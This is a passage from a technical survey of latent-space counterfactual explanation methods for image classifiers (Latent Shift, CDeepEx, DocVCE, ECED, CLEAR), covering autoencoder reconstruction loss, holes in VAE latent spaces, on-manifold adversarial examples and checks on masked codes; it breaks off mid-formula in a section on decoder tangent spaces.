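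$\lambda$ must be large enough to change the image visibly without distorting it, so Cohen and colleagues search for suitable limits for each image. Their pseudocode starts at zero and lowers $\lambda$ by 10 at a time until the prediction stops falling or has dropped by 0.5, or until $\lambda$ reaches −1,000. The main text gives different targets, a 30 percent fall in the prediction at one end of the range and a 5 percent rise at the other. The range favours lowering the prediction because they found a disease easiest to recognise when the sequence of images removed it, whereas earlier methods had exaggerated it.

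To turn the sequence into a saliency map, Latent Shift gives each pixel $i$ its largest departure from the unshifted reconstruction:

$$s_i = \max_\lambda \bigl|x'_{\lambda,i} - x'_{0,i}\bigr|.$$

This map compares decoded images only with each other, so unlike ABELE's map, it excludes reconstruction error. Cohen and colleagues also tried other ways to combine the images, such as subtracting one end of the sequence from the other, and could hardly tell the resulting maps apart.

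### CDeepEx, a forerunner

Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, had already moved latent codes to explain why a classifier chose class $a$ and not class $b$. They look for the code nearest to $z$ at which the two classes are equally likely and every other class is less likely:

$$\min_{z'} \lVert z' - z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log \Phi_a(y) = \log \Phi_b(y) \ge \log \Phi_c(y) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other class } c.$$

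Here $y$ is the decoded image plus the residual from the first reconstruction, a correction that Apicella and colleagues also use. Without the inequality, the search often ended at an image that the classifier assigned to a third class, and features of that class appeared in the explanation.

Two experiments with CDeepEx test whether the pictures it produces depend on the classifier or only on the generative model. In the first, a digit classifier was first trained without any eights, then shown more and more of them, and saved when its accuracy on eights was 0, 30, 60 and 99 percent. The generative model stayed the same, but the answers to "why not an eight?" looked more like eights as the accuracy rose. In the second, a classifier was trained on data in which every eight had a small grey square in the upper left corner. It recognised only 5 percent of ordinary eights, and labelled 77 percent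 of other digits as eights when they had the square. CDeepEx added the square to the picture, while LIME and two other methods failed to reveal it. The tests are convincing because the right answer is known, though the method can succeed only if the generative model can draw the square.

Their best-known example is less secure. A classifier meant to distinguish blonde from dark-haired women appeared to rely on eye colour. Feghahati and colleagues checked this by lightening the eyes in a photograph by hand. The score for "blonde" rose as predicted, but only by a few hundredths, and the score for dark hair stayed above 0.9. The test shows that the classifier responds to eye colour, but not that eye colour decides the class.

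### What reconstruction removes

Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift on three published classifiers with the same architecture. XRV-all was trained on seven X-ray datasets and XRV-mimic_ch on one. The company JF Healthcare built the third for a public competition, in which it once ranked first. For all three, they used the same autoencoder, which compresses a 224×224-pixel X-ray into 4,608 values.

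To measure what this autoencoder loses, Cohen and colleagues compared the classifiers' predictions on X-rays before and after reconstruction, without any shift. They used 500 images for each combination of classifier, disease and label. Reconstruction lowered the predictions by 0.12 on average for images with the disease and by 0.04 for images without it.

A uniform fall in scores would do little harm because the classifier could still separate the two groups, so the gap between their mean scores is more informative. The table shows these means before and after reconstruction for some of the combinations. Effusion is fluid around the lungs, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, pneumothorax is air around a lung that makes it collapse, and atelectasis is a part of the lung that fails to expand.

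| Classifier and disease | With the disease | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all, effusion | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.26 |
| XRV-all, pneumothorax | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| XRV-mimic_ch, cardiomegaly | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| JF Healthcare, effusion | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| JF Healthcare, cardiomegaly | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 0.14 |
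| JF Healthcare, atelectasis | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.17 → 0.02 |

For the JF Healthcare classifier, reconstruction lowers the scores of diseased lungs and raises those of healthy ones. This closes nearly three quarters of the gap between them for effusion and almost all of it for atelectasis. The mean score for effusion falls by 41 percent before the latent code is changed, which is more than the 30 percent fall that the search for $\lambda$ aims at. An animation for this classifier therefore starts from an image that has already lost much of the evidence. The same autoencoder does much less damage for the two XRV classifiers. Whether reconstruction is good enough therefore depends on both the classifier and the autoencoder, and has to be measured for each pair.

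The evidence on code length comes mostly from inspecting images by eye. When Cohen and colleagues varied the code length and explained predictions of cardiomegaly, long codes produced spotty changes around the heart that did not clearly alter its size. Shorter codes let them control the size of the heart, but very short ones lost small features such as the ribs in the reconstruction. They chose 4,608 values as a compromise, tuned to the diseases they studied, and warn that the autoencoder may represent other diseases less well.

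Cohen and colleagues tried to support this choice by measuring the maps' overlap with boxes experts had drawn around the heart, but the results are unclear. According to the main text, longer codes give higher overlap, even though the explanations look no better. According to the appendix, longer codes reduce the reconstruction error, but there is no strong trend in the overlap. The measurements come from ten images of one medical condition, so a weak trend could easily be due to chance. Late in training, the overlap fell while the reconstruction error was still improving, which fits the idea that the two conditions conflict. Cohen and colleagues suspect that learning small details makes it harder for the code to control large features.

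### Expert masks, random weights and two radiologists

For the main comparison, Cohen and colleagues used 80 images per disease. From each map they kept the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the expert's mask contains, which favours every method equally. They then measured intersection over union, which is the area the map and the mask share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the results for XRV-all. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it.

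| Disease | AUC | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Effusion | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

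Across the three classifiers, Latent Shift has the highest overlap in 6 of 14 comparisons, about as often as the plain gradient. Overlap varies so much between images that most of the differences mean little. For JF Healthcare, the plain gradient has higher overlap than Latent Shift on all three diseases, for example 0.45 against 0.35 for cardiomegaly. This could be because the autoencoder removed evidence that this classifier uses, which would not affect the plain gradient because it needs no autoencoder, but three diseases are too few to establish this.

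Low overlap may also result from how the classifier makes its predictions. One of the radiologists in the study described below was sure that the model sometimes predicts pneumothorax because it detects a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A faithful map would then mark the tube and score badly. Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their results whether the maps, the masks or the classifiers are wrong.

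They also tested whether the maps depend on the classifier by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and comparing each new map with the original. Latent Shift's maps lost their resemblance to the original fastest, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed even when much of the network was random. Latent Shift's result rules out the decoder alone determining the map. But the test can't detect missing evidence, and a method whose maps changed erratically would also pass.

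Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, then judged 240 predictions by XRV-all, half of them false positives. They saw each image twice, once with maps from the three older methods side by side and once with Latent Shift's map and animation. Each time they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. With Latent Shift, their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher (p = 0.01). For false positives it was 0.04 points higher (p = 0.57), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

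An explanation that helps people catch errors should lower their confidence in wrong predictions, and Latent Shift did not. The study also does not establish that Latent Shift raises confidence more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. If the 240 ratings of each kind are treated as independent, the difference between the two increases is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09. The benefit could have come from the latent code or simply from the animation, which the older methods lacked. Both radiologists preferred Latent Shift, and one called it more intuitive, which is evidence that it is usable. However, ABELE's survey has already shown that people can become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

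Latent Shift can also compare classifiers. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) generates a counterfactual image for one classifier and gives it to another. If both predictions fall, this is taken to mean that both classifiers used the features the shift removed. This is an easy way to check, for example, whether a classifier for one facial attribute relies on another attribute. But it assumes that the decoder can change features separately. If the decoder always removes spoons along with chocolate sauce, a classifier that uses only the spoon and one that uses only the sauce will appear to use the same feature.

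### Two codes instead of one

Most later methods replace the simple autoencoder with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which has two codes, so it can keep one short and still reconstruct the image well. The short semantic code describes the main content of the image, and a noise map as large as the image holds the remaining fine details. The decoder starts from the noise map and removes noise step by step, guided by the semantic code.

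Ha and Bender explain regressors, which predict a number such as a person's age. A regressor has no class to switch, so they choose a target value, such as 80 for a young face, and change only the semantic code until the prediction is close to the target. A small penalty keeps the code near its starting point. They compared this method with one that changes pixels directly and uses a diffusion model to filter out unnatural changes. The two tasks were predicting how red a small square is in an artificial image and predicting age from photographs of faces. As before, a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means that the edited images, as a set, are more similar to the originals.

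| | Pixel editing | Latent editing |
|---|---|---|
| Squares: error in the square's colour | 0.13 | 0.167 |
| Squares: unwanted change in the background | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Squares: FID | 38.1 | 121.9 |
| Faces: disagreement with a second regressor | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| Faces: FID | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Faces: attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Faces: still recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |

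On the squares, latent editing is worse in every respect. It lost the faint background noise, and in one image it also moved the square. The noise map should have preserved these details, but it does not guarantee an exact copy once the semantic code changes. The search also never changes the noise map, so, as with the residual in the rate-distortion section, no explanation can attribute the classifier's output to anything stored there.

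On the faces, the edits look more realistic but change more of the person. Ha and Bender treat agreement between a second regressor's predictions and the first's as a sign that an edit is meaningful and does not merely exploit a quirk of the first regressor. This is reasonable for judging realism but can be misleading for judging faithfulness. If the first regressor does rely on a quirk, an accurate explanation has to show it, and the two regressors' predictions will then differ.

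The most useful result came from testing an explanation outside the latent space. To raise the regressor's age predictions for young faces, the method often added glasses. Ha and Bender therefore used a separate image editor to paint glasses onto several real photographs. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case, which confirmed the hypothesis that glasses raise the prediction. The editor is also a generative model and may have altered the skin around the eyes, but it is unlikely to share the errors of the model that produced the explanation.

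### Documents

*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that sort scanned documents into types such as letters, memos and scientific articles. It uses latent diffusion, in which an autoencoder compresses the image into a code and a diffusion model works on that code. A document image of 3×256×256 values becomes a code of 3×64×64, or 12,288 values.

The first condition, which they state explicitly, is that the autoencoder must reconstruct documents well. Otherwise the classifier's gradients are not useful, because the classifier learned from real documents. An existing autoencoder, trained by others on general images, sometimes added coloured artefacts to grey pages, so they trained it further on 11 million documents. This shows that a general autoencoder can't be relied on without checking it, and that adapting one to a single kind of image can take considerable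 effort.

DocVCE adds noise to a document's latent code and then removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the clean code, decodes it, runs the classifier on the result and follows the gradient towards the target class, with a penalty for moving too far from the original code. This procedure produced adversarial examples even though the edits were made in latent space. Saifullah and colleagues therefore adopted a filter from LDCE, an earlier method. The diffusion model has learned what each class looks like, so it also provides a direction towards the target class. Wherever the classifier's gradient differs from that direction by more than 45 degrees, the filter sets the gradient to zero.

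The filter improves the pictures but makes them depend less on the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises memos by a mark that one office's scanner leaves on the page. If the diffusion model does not associate the mark with memos, the filter discards the gradients that would reveal it, and the explanation shows a typical memo header instead.

The last step of DocVCE uses masking again. It divides the generated document into large patches and puts the original pixels back into each one. If the classifier still predicts the new class with little loss of confidence, the original patch stays. Otherwise the method divides the patch into smaller ones and tries again, down to 16×16 pixels. This is a version of the deletion game in which the generated document supplies the replacement values. Restoring a patch also removes its reconstruction error.

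DocVCE reached the target class in 98.6 percent of cases on 10,000 business documents with one standard classifier (ConvNeXt). Refining the results by restoring original patches reduced the total pixel difference from 7,034 to 1,739, while the mean confidence fell from 99.8 to 93.5 percent. In one example, the diffusion model had changed the title, the header and the signature to turn a letter into a memo. Changing the header alone was enough, but the unrefined picture would have suggested that all three mattered. Saifullah and colleagues expect the refinement to work less well on photographs, which lack the blank background that makes patches easy to join.

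### Confining the edit

Photographs need a different way to keep unrelated regions unchanged. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) present ECED, which first chooses the region to edit by thresholding a saliency map from Score-CAM. Score-CAM measures how strongly the classifier's internal activations support the original class. ECED then scales the thresholded map down to the size of the latent code, sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the chosen region and uses a diffusion model to redraw the inside.

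The autoencoder would still alter the background, so ECED tunes the decoder and the background part of the code for each photograph in 500 steps, and an explanation takes about 150 seconds. The edits are often persuasive. For example, to turn an Egyptian cat into a Persian one, the method makes the fur longer and fluffier and leaves the surroundings alone.

However, the counterfactual can now show only evidence that Score-CAM has found. In the earlier example of chocolate sauce, if the saliency map missed the spoon, the edit could not change it. Luu and colleagues checked that the classifier relies on the edited details by applying Score-CAM to the finished pictures, but this is hardly independent evidence, since Score-CAM also chose the region. The threshold also matters, because using a smaller region lowered the share of images that reached the new class from 100 to 95 percent.

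Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, handle the background more simply, by pasting the original pixels back. If $M$ marks the region open to editing, the final image is

$$M \odot D(z') + (1 - M) \odot x .$$

The CLEAR paper gives two reasons why latent methods have been less faithful to the original image than pixel methods. One is reconstruction by the autoencoder. The other is that the classifier's gradient and the generative model may pull the code in opposite directions. CLEAR splits the gradient into a part along the model's own direction of movement and a part at right angles to it. When the first part opposes the model, CLEAR weakens it, or removes it entirely if the conflict is strong.

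When the task was to add or remove a smile in photographs of faces, the FID was 13.6 for a version of LDCE, 7.56 for ECED, 2.51 for *MaskDiME* (2026), a fast method that edits pixels inside a mask, and 2.18 for CLEAR. CLEAR also ran 2.5 times as fast as *MaskDiME*. The latent methods have therefore caught up, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the pasted pixels from that of the modified gradient. Most of a CLEAR image consists of original pixels, so its FID is bound to be low. For smiles, the editable region starts from the 5 percent of pixels that another saliency method, Grad-CAM, ranks highest, plus a margin.

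Pasting does not remove the reconstruction error inside the region, where it matters most. If the autoencoder smooths the skin around the mouth, the prediction may change partly for that reason. Pasting the unedited reconstruction into the same region and classifying the result would show how much of the change is due to the autoencoder.

### Pixels or codes

All these comparisons are between whole systems. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) instead compares versions of one method that differ only in where they make the edits. The pixel version omits the autoencoder and uses the same search to change the pixels directly. The test used 100 photographs of zebras and sorrel horses, and the goal was to turn each animal into the other. COUT, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when a few changes are enough to shift the prediction to the new class.

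| Edited | Mask | FID | Similarity to the original | COUT | Reached the new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | Integrated Gradients | 26.8 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Code | None | 70.1 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Code | Integrated Gradients | 60.2 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Code | Gradients summed during a first edit | 48.6 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 99% |

Without a mask, editing the code is only slightly better than editing pixels, whereas adding a good mask in latent space improves the results much more. The pixel version with a mask has by far the best FID, but its COUT of 0.07 suggests that the change consists of many scattered pixels that matter only together. The pictures support this, since they show artefacts and altered pixels even in the background. A low FID here means that the photograph has hardly changed, as with an adversarial example. *MaskDiME*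 and CLEAR also rank above the older methods on FID, but their low scores are therefore weak evidence that the edits are meaningful.

### A small code of 12,288 values

The codes in these methods are far longer than ABELE's, both in absolute terms and usually in relation to the image:

| Method | Values in the image | Values in the code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABELE, small photographs | 3,072 | 16 | 192 |
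| ABELE, skin lesions | 150,528 | 256 | 588 |
| Latent Shift | 50,176 | 4,608 | 11 |
| DocVCE | 196,608 | 12,288 | 16 |
| CLEAR | 196,608 | 4,096 | 48 |
| ECED | 786,432 | 16,384 | 48 |

The rate-distortion section gave three reasons for a short code: it is easy to search, easy to read, and unlikely to produce unnatural images. Search is no longer a problem, even with about $10^{3{,}699}$ binary masks over 12,288 entries, because a gradient gives a direction for every entry at once. Users don't have to read the entries either, because they look at the decoded images.

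DocVCE's latent code is a 64×64 grid with three numbers in each cell, and each cell corresponds roughly to a 4×4 patch of pixels. Masking a cell is therefore much like masking a patch, except that the decoder smooths the edges. ECED and CLEAR use this correspondence when they scale a pixel mask down to the grid of the code. Like a saliency map, a mask over such a code shows where the evidence is but not which feature it belongs to.

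Keeping the images natural remains difficult. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, measured the problem with Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator that they used without further training. The task was to change whether a classifier labels a person as blond. For the 128×128-pixel photographs they used, the generator's code has 4,096 values, fewer than Latent Shift's. Zeid and Bender count a change of class as non-adversarial if a second classifier, trained to imitate the first but respond more smoothly to small changes in the image, also changes its prediction. When they followed the original classifier's gradient, only 44.4 percent of the successful edits were non-adversarial. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image raised the share to 80.0 percent, and following the gradient of a smoothed classifier raised it to 86.7 percent.

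A code of a few thousand values is therefore long enough for adversarial changes to pass through the decoder. But the 86.7 percent figure makes the method look better than it is, because one smoothed classifier guides the edits and a similarly trained one evaluates them. Guiding edits with a smoothed classifier also raises the same doubt as DocVCE's filter. The edits will leave out anything that affects the original classifier but not the smoothed one, even though that may be what the user needs to know.

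Zeid and Bender also ran a test that does not depend on such a judgement. They trained classifiers on data with a known false clue, used the counterfactual images to correct them, and measured the share of errors this removed. In one dataset, tissue samples with cancer came from one hospital and healthy ones from another. SCE-LITE-HQ removed 47.9 percent of the errors, compared with 22.2 percent for the next best method, so its images must have exposed the clue to some extent. In another dataset, hair colour was correlated with sex. SCE-LITE-HQ removed 21.6 percent of the errors there, and DiME, an older pixel-space method, removed 21.7 percent, although 100 percent of SCE-LITE-HQ's edits were non-adversarial and only 19.5 percent of DiME's were. Edits that fail the smoothed-classifier test can evidently still carry information about what the original classifier uses.

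## Gaps in the latent space and what the decoder does there

Latent masking relies on the decoder to keep the classifier's input natural. But a decoder turns any list of numbers of the right length into an image. It is trained only on codes that the encoder produced from training images, so reducing the reconstruction error corrects its output only for codes like those. For any other code the decoder extrapolates, and the resulting image may be off-manifold.

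### The prior and the codes of real images

The prior $p(z)$ of a VAE, usually a standard Gaussian, is the distribution towards which training pulls the codes. The aggregated posterior is the distribution of the codes that real images receive, averaged over the $N$ training images:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z \mid x_n).$$

In practice, the aggregated posterior differs from the prior, so a code drawn from the prior may not resemble those used in training. Regions where the prior has high density and the aggregated posterior has almost none are called holes, and *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that codes from these regions almost never appear in training. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, show the problem using two-dimensional codes for points in five clusters. The codes leave parts of the prior uncovered,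 and random draws from those parts can decode badly.

An identity explains why training leaves holes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x_n)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr) + I(x;z).$$

The left side is the penalty that a VAE minimises along with the reconstruction error. The last term is the information that codes carry about their images. Reconstruction depends on this information, so training cannot bring the penalty to zero without making the code useless. The remaining divergence barely penalises holes, because it averages only over the codes that real images receive. If $q$ had the same shape as the prior except for a hole containing 10 percent of the prior's probability, the divergence would be only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$.

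### Masking a code on a circle

Suppose the images show an object from every angle, and the two entries of the code are the cosine and sine of that angle. All real codes then lie on a circle of radius 1. Setting the first entry of $(0.6, 0.8)$ to zero gives $(0, 0.8)$, which is 0.2 inside the circle. Setting both entries to zero gives the centre, which is at distance 1 from every real code, so nothing in training determines the decoder's output there.

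The table compares the densities of these codes, assuming that all angles are equally common and that the encoder spreads each image's code with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Code | Density under the prior | Density under the aggregated posterior |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the original | 0.097 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.116 | 0.096 |
| (0, 0) | 0.159 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

Each masked entry raises a code's density under the prior but lowers its density under the distribution of real codes, so a check based on the prior would give the best score to the code least typical of real codes.

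The trouble comes from dependence between the entries. Zero is a perfectly ordinary value for the first entry, and 0.8 is ordinary for the second, but no real image combines them. Any method that masks one entry at a time has to choose a replacement value, and the choices behave differently:

- The mean is no better than zero. The average of all codes on the circle is its centre.
- A draw from the prior puts the new code within 0.1 of the circle only 23 percent of the time. About a third of the draws are larger than 1 in size, which is impossible for a real code.
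- A value taken from another image's code, as in de Mijolla and colleagues' method, does so 27 percent of the time. The value is always realistic, but the combination usually isn't.
- A conditional draw takes the other entry into account. If the second entry is 0.8, the first must be 0.6 or −0.6, so the new code always lies on the circle. One has to draw one of these values rather than average them, since their average is again zero.

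Conditional replacement has a drawback already seen with inpainting. Half of the draws put back the original 0.6 and change nothing. If the classifier uses only the size of the first entry, not its sign, conditional draws never change its score, so the entry appears irrelevant. No replacement of the first entry alone can avoid this and stay on the circle, because its size cannot change unless the second entry changes too. Masking such entries as a group works better. Replacing both with the code of another image always gives a point on the circle, though the explanation can then attribute importance only to the pair.

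If the aggregated posterior matched a standard Gaussian prior exactly, the entries of a code would be independent, and draws from the prior would be safe replacements. Zero would still be a poor replacement in a code with many entries, even though it is the most likely value of each entry. With 100 entries, nearly all codes have a Euclidean norm between 8 and 12, and setting half of the entries to zero reduces a typical norm of 10 to about 7.

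### What decoders draw in the holes

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, trained VAEs on coloured digits, faces and CIFAR-10 photographs to see what holes look like. They drew codes from the prior and decoded those with the lowest density under the aggregated posterior. The digits had thickened strokes, and the faces and photographs had strong white backgrounds. These codes were scattered throughout the latent space, so a user can't avoid them by staying out of one region. However, they were deliberately chosen as the worst codes, and the training data contained similar images, though rarely, so a hole may produce an unusual picture rather than an obviously broken one.

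The VAE's likelihood estimates did not reliably identify bad images. They were lower for bad digits than for real ones, but higher for bad faces and photographs than for real ones.

Better reconstruction also widened the gap between the aggregated posterior and the prior. On CIFAR-10, Rosca and colleagues trained the same architecture with two output distributions, one of which allowed more accurate reconstruction. The divergence was 256.7 for the more accurate model and 44.7 for the other. Their explanation is that accurate reconstruction requires each code to carry more information about its image, which moves it further from a prior that contains none. So the two conditions on the autoencoder can conflict even when the code length stays the same.

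*Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the codes from that of the decoder by keeping a trained VAE and changing only the distribution from which codes are drawn. One alternative, from *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (Aneja, Schwing and colleagues, 2020), gives more weight to codes that resemble those of real images. The other is the 2025 paper's own learned prior, which also chooses among 500 candidates for each code. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance between decoded and real images, so lower is better.

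| Source of the codes | MNIST | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 19.34 | 48.73 | 108.6 |
| Reweighted prior | 13.64 | 41.30 | 92.33 |
| Learned prior with candidates | 8.10 | 35.90 | 76.43 |

With the decoder unchanged, the reweighted prior lowers the distance by 15 to 29 percent and the learned prior lowers it by 26 to 58 percent. This is good evidence that the location of a code matters. But these experiments draw whole codes from a prior, while masking keeps some entries of a real code, so they don't show how often masking puts a code in a hole.

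*Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel to masking. The latent code is the average of features from 23 layers of a fixed vision network. A standard decoder, trained only on complete averages, reconstructs images well from them, but leaving out a single shallow layer can lower reconstruction quality by 3 decibels, which means about twice the squared error.

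Findings from text differ, and they are weak evidence about image decoders because a text decoder can write a fluent sentence while ignoring its code. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, found no holes in plain VAEs trained on text. The encoder gave every sentence nearly the same distribution as the prior, so the codes carried almost no information about the sentences. Holes appeared once other methods had made the codes informative, which agrees with the identity above.

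### Closing the gaps

Dutta and colleagues found that a very high weight on the KL penalty removes the holes, but the images are still poor because the VAE reconstructs badly. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, explain that at such weights some entries of the latent code stop carrying information and the decoder ignores them. Masking such an entry does not change the image, so it reveals nothing about the classifier.

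Saha and colleagues therefore penalise only the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. They estimate the density of real codes by placing a small Gaussian around the code of each image in a sample, and report that this works for codes of more than 100 entries. ABELE's adversarial autoencoder uses a discriminator to reduce the same mismatch. There is further reason to doubt ABELE's filter, because Rosca and colleagues found that discriminators underestimate the mismatch even when fully trained, and that adversarial autoencoders with 1,000 or more entries performed poorly on coloured digits and failed on faces.

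The distribution of whole codes has to match the prior to rule out holes. Zhang and colleagues match each entry to the prior separately, which keeps all entries in use but can still leave holes. Suppose the first entry follows a standard Gaussian and the second equals either the first or its negative, with equal probability. Each entry matches the prior perfectly, yet all codes lie on two diagonal lines. Setting the second entry of $(1, 1)$ to zero gives $(1, 0)$, which is about 0.7 from the nearest line.

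Reweighting can also produce approximate conditional replacements. The user keeps the unmasked entries, draws many candidates for the masked ones from the prior, weights each completed code by $q(z)/p(z)$, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. This needs no retraining, but if many entries are masked, almost all candidates will have negligible weight.

Diffusion models have no such holes at the start of generation. As De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker explain, they add noise until every image follows the same Gaussian, so the aggregated posterior equals the prior by construction. But their latent variables are noisy copies of the image, as large as the image itself, and have no separate meanings that would make them useful to mask. Methods such as DocVCE run diffusion on an autoencoder's code instead. Diffusion can then move an edited code back towards the codes of real images,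 but it may restore the evidence that the edit removed.

Training the decoder on incomplete codes carries a similar risk. Du and colleagues trained theirs to rebuild the whole image from random subsets of layers, which reduced the loss from leaving out one layer to less than 0.5 decibels. This clearly helps image generation, but when such a decoder is used for explanation, it may put the masked feature back, as an inpainter does.

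### Natural images that mislead the classifier

A classifier can also fail on natural images, so avoiding the holes is not enough. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong although its original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They found such examples for artificial letters, whose manifold they knew exactly, and, using learned decoders, for handwritten characters, clothing and faces. These examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, which left the manifold almost at right angles. They also became rarer when the classifier was trained on more images, so Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors. Most of the altered faces were not very realistic, so the evidence for faces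 is weaker.

If masking an entry changes the class in this way, the classifier really does behave like this, but the change may reveal only a mistake close to this image. A user could wrongly conclude that the masked feature normally decides the class.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much classifiers' accuracy falls when pixels or latent codes are deliberately changed. The "hardened" classifiers had been trained on images with adversarial pixel changes.

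| Classifier | Original images | Pixel changes | Latent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Training a classifier to resist pixel changes does little to protect it against latent changes. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) also finds no positive association between the two kinds of robustness. This weakens Zeid and Bender's test, which counts an edit as meaningful if it also changes a smoothed classifier's prediction. Agreement between ordinary classifiers may not be much better evidence that an edit is meaningful, since *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports that changes to the code of a pretrained image autoencoder transfer well from one classifier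 to others.

However, the accuracy figures probably overstate the problem. Xiao and colleagues concede that their latent changes can move an image far from the original. They use class-specific generators to preserve the label, but a learned generator cannot guarantee this, so some apparent errors may be reasonable answers to changed images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids this difficulty by using a known generator and recomputing the true label after each change. Latent changes then had only limited success in fooling classifiers, while pixel changes could fool an ordinary classifier on almost any image.

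### Checks on a masked code

Several checks can reveal these failures before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. They depend on the classifier giving the reconstruction of the unmasked image nearly the same score as the original.

1. Estimate the density of the masked code under the aggregated posterior, using the codes of many training images, and compare it with the densities of real images held out from training. A code that scores below nearly all of them is probably in a hole. The prior density is no substitute, as the circle shows.
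2. Encode the decoded image again. If the new code is far from the masked one, compared with the same error for real images, the decoder did not draw what the code specified. If the new code itself lies in a hole, the image is probably unusual. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, found that unfamiliar images tend to land in holes when the encoder confines all codes to a bounded region. They also warn that density alone can mislead, because a change of coordinates can give a point almost any density, so this check should accompany the first.
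3. Repeat the masking with zeros, values from other images and conditional draws. If only zeros lower the score, the cause may be the hole. If everything except conditional draws lowers it, the other entries may already imply the masked one, or the unrealistic combinations may have disturbed the classifier.
4. Move from the original code to the masked one in small steps and look at the images. A score that collapses while the picture hardly changes suggests an adversarial effect. For very small steps, one can also use the tangent-space tests described in the next section.
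5. Make random edits to other entries that change the decoded image by the same amount. If they lower the score just as often, the masked entry has no special importance.
6. Ask people who don't know the classifier's answer which class the decoded image shows. If they also see a different class, the classifier may simply be right about the new image.
7. Make the same change to real photographs without the autoencoder, as Ha and Bender did by painting glasses onto faces. If the score does not move, the latent explanation has probably described the decoder's images rather than the classifier's use of the feature.

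## Tests of whether staying on the data manifold makes explanations reliable

The checks on a masked code are all meant to give the classifier only images like those it was trained on. Off the data manifold a classifier extrapolates, so an explanation built from its outputs there may describe behaviour that plays no part in any real decision. Anders and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that explanations can depend on off-manifold behaviour that never appears on ordinary data. But an explanation confined to the manifold is not necessarily faithful. Researchers have tested this by measuring how closely saliency maps follow the manifold, and by working out which features receive credit when a method uses only natural inputs.

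### The tangent space of a decoder

A curved surface looks flat up close. The tangent space at an image is the flat approximation to the data manifold near that image, and it contains the directions in which the image can change slightly while remaining natural. For the sculpted face in the first section, turning the camera a little gives one such direction and dimming the light gives another.

A decoder makes the tangent space computable through its Jacobian, the matrix $J$ of derivatives from the analysis of Latent Shift. A small change $\delta$ in the code gives

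$$D(z + \delta) \approx D(z) + J\delta .$$

Every small change the decoder can make is therefore a combination of the $k$ columns of $J$, so these columns span the tangent space. If no column is a combination of the others, the matrix

$$P = J (J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top$$

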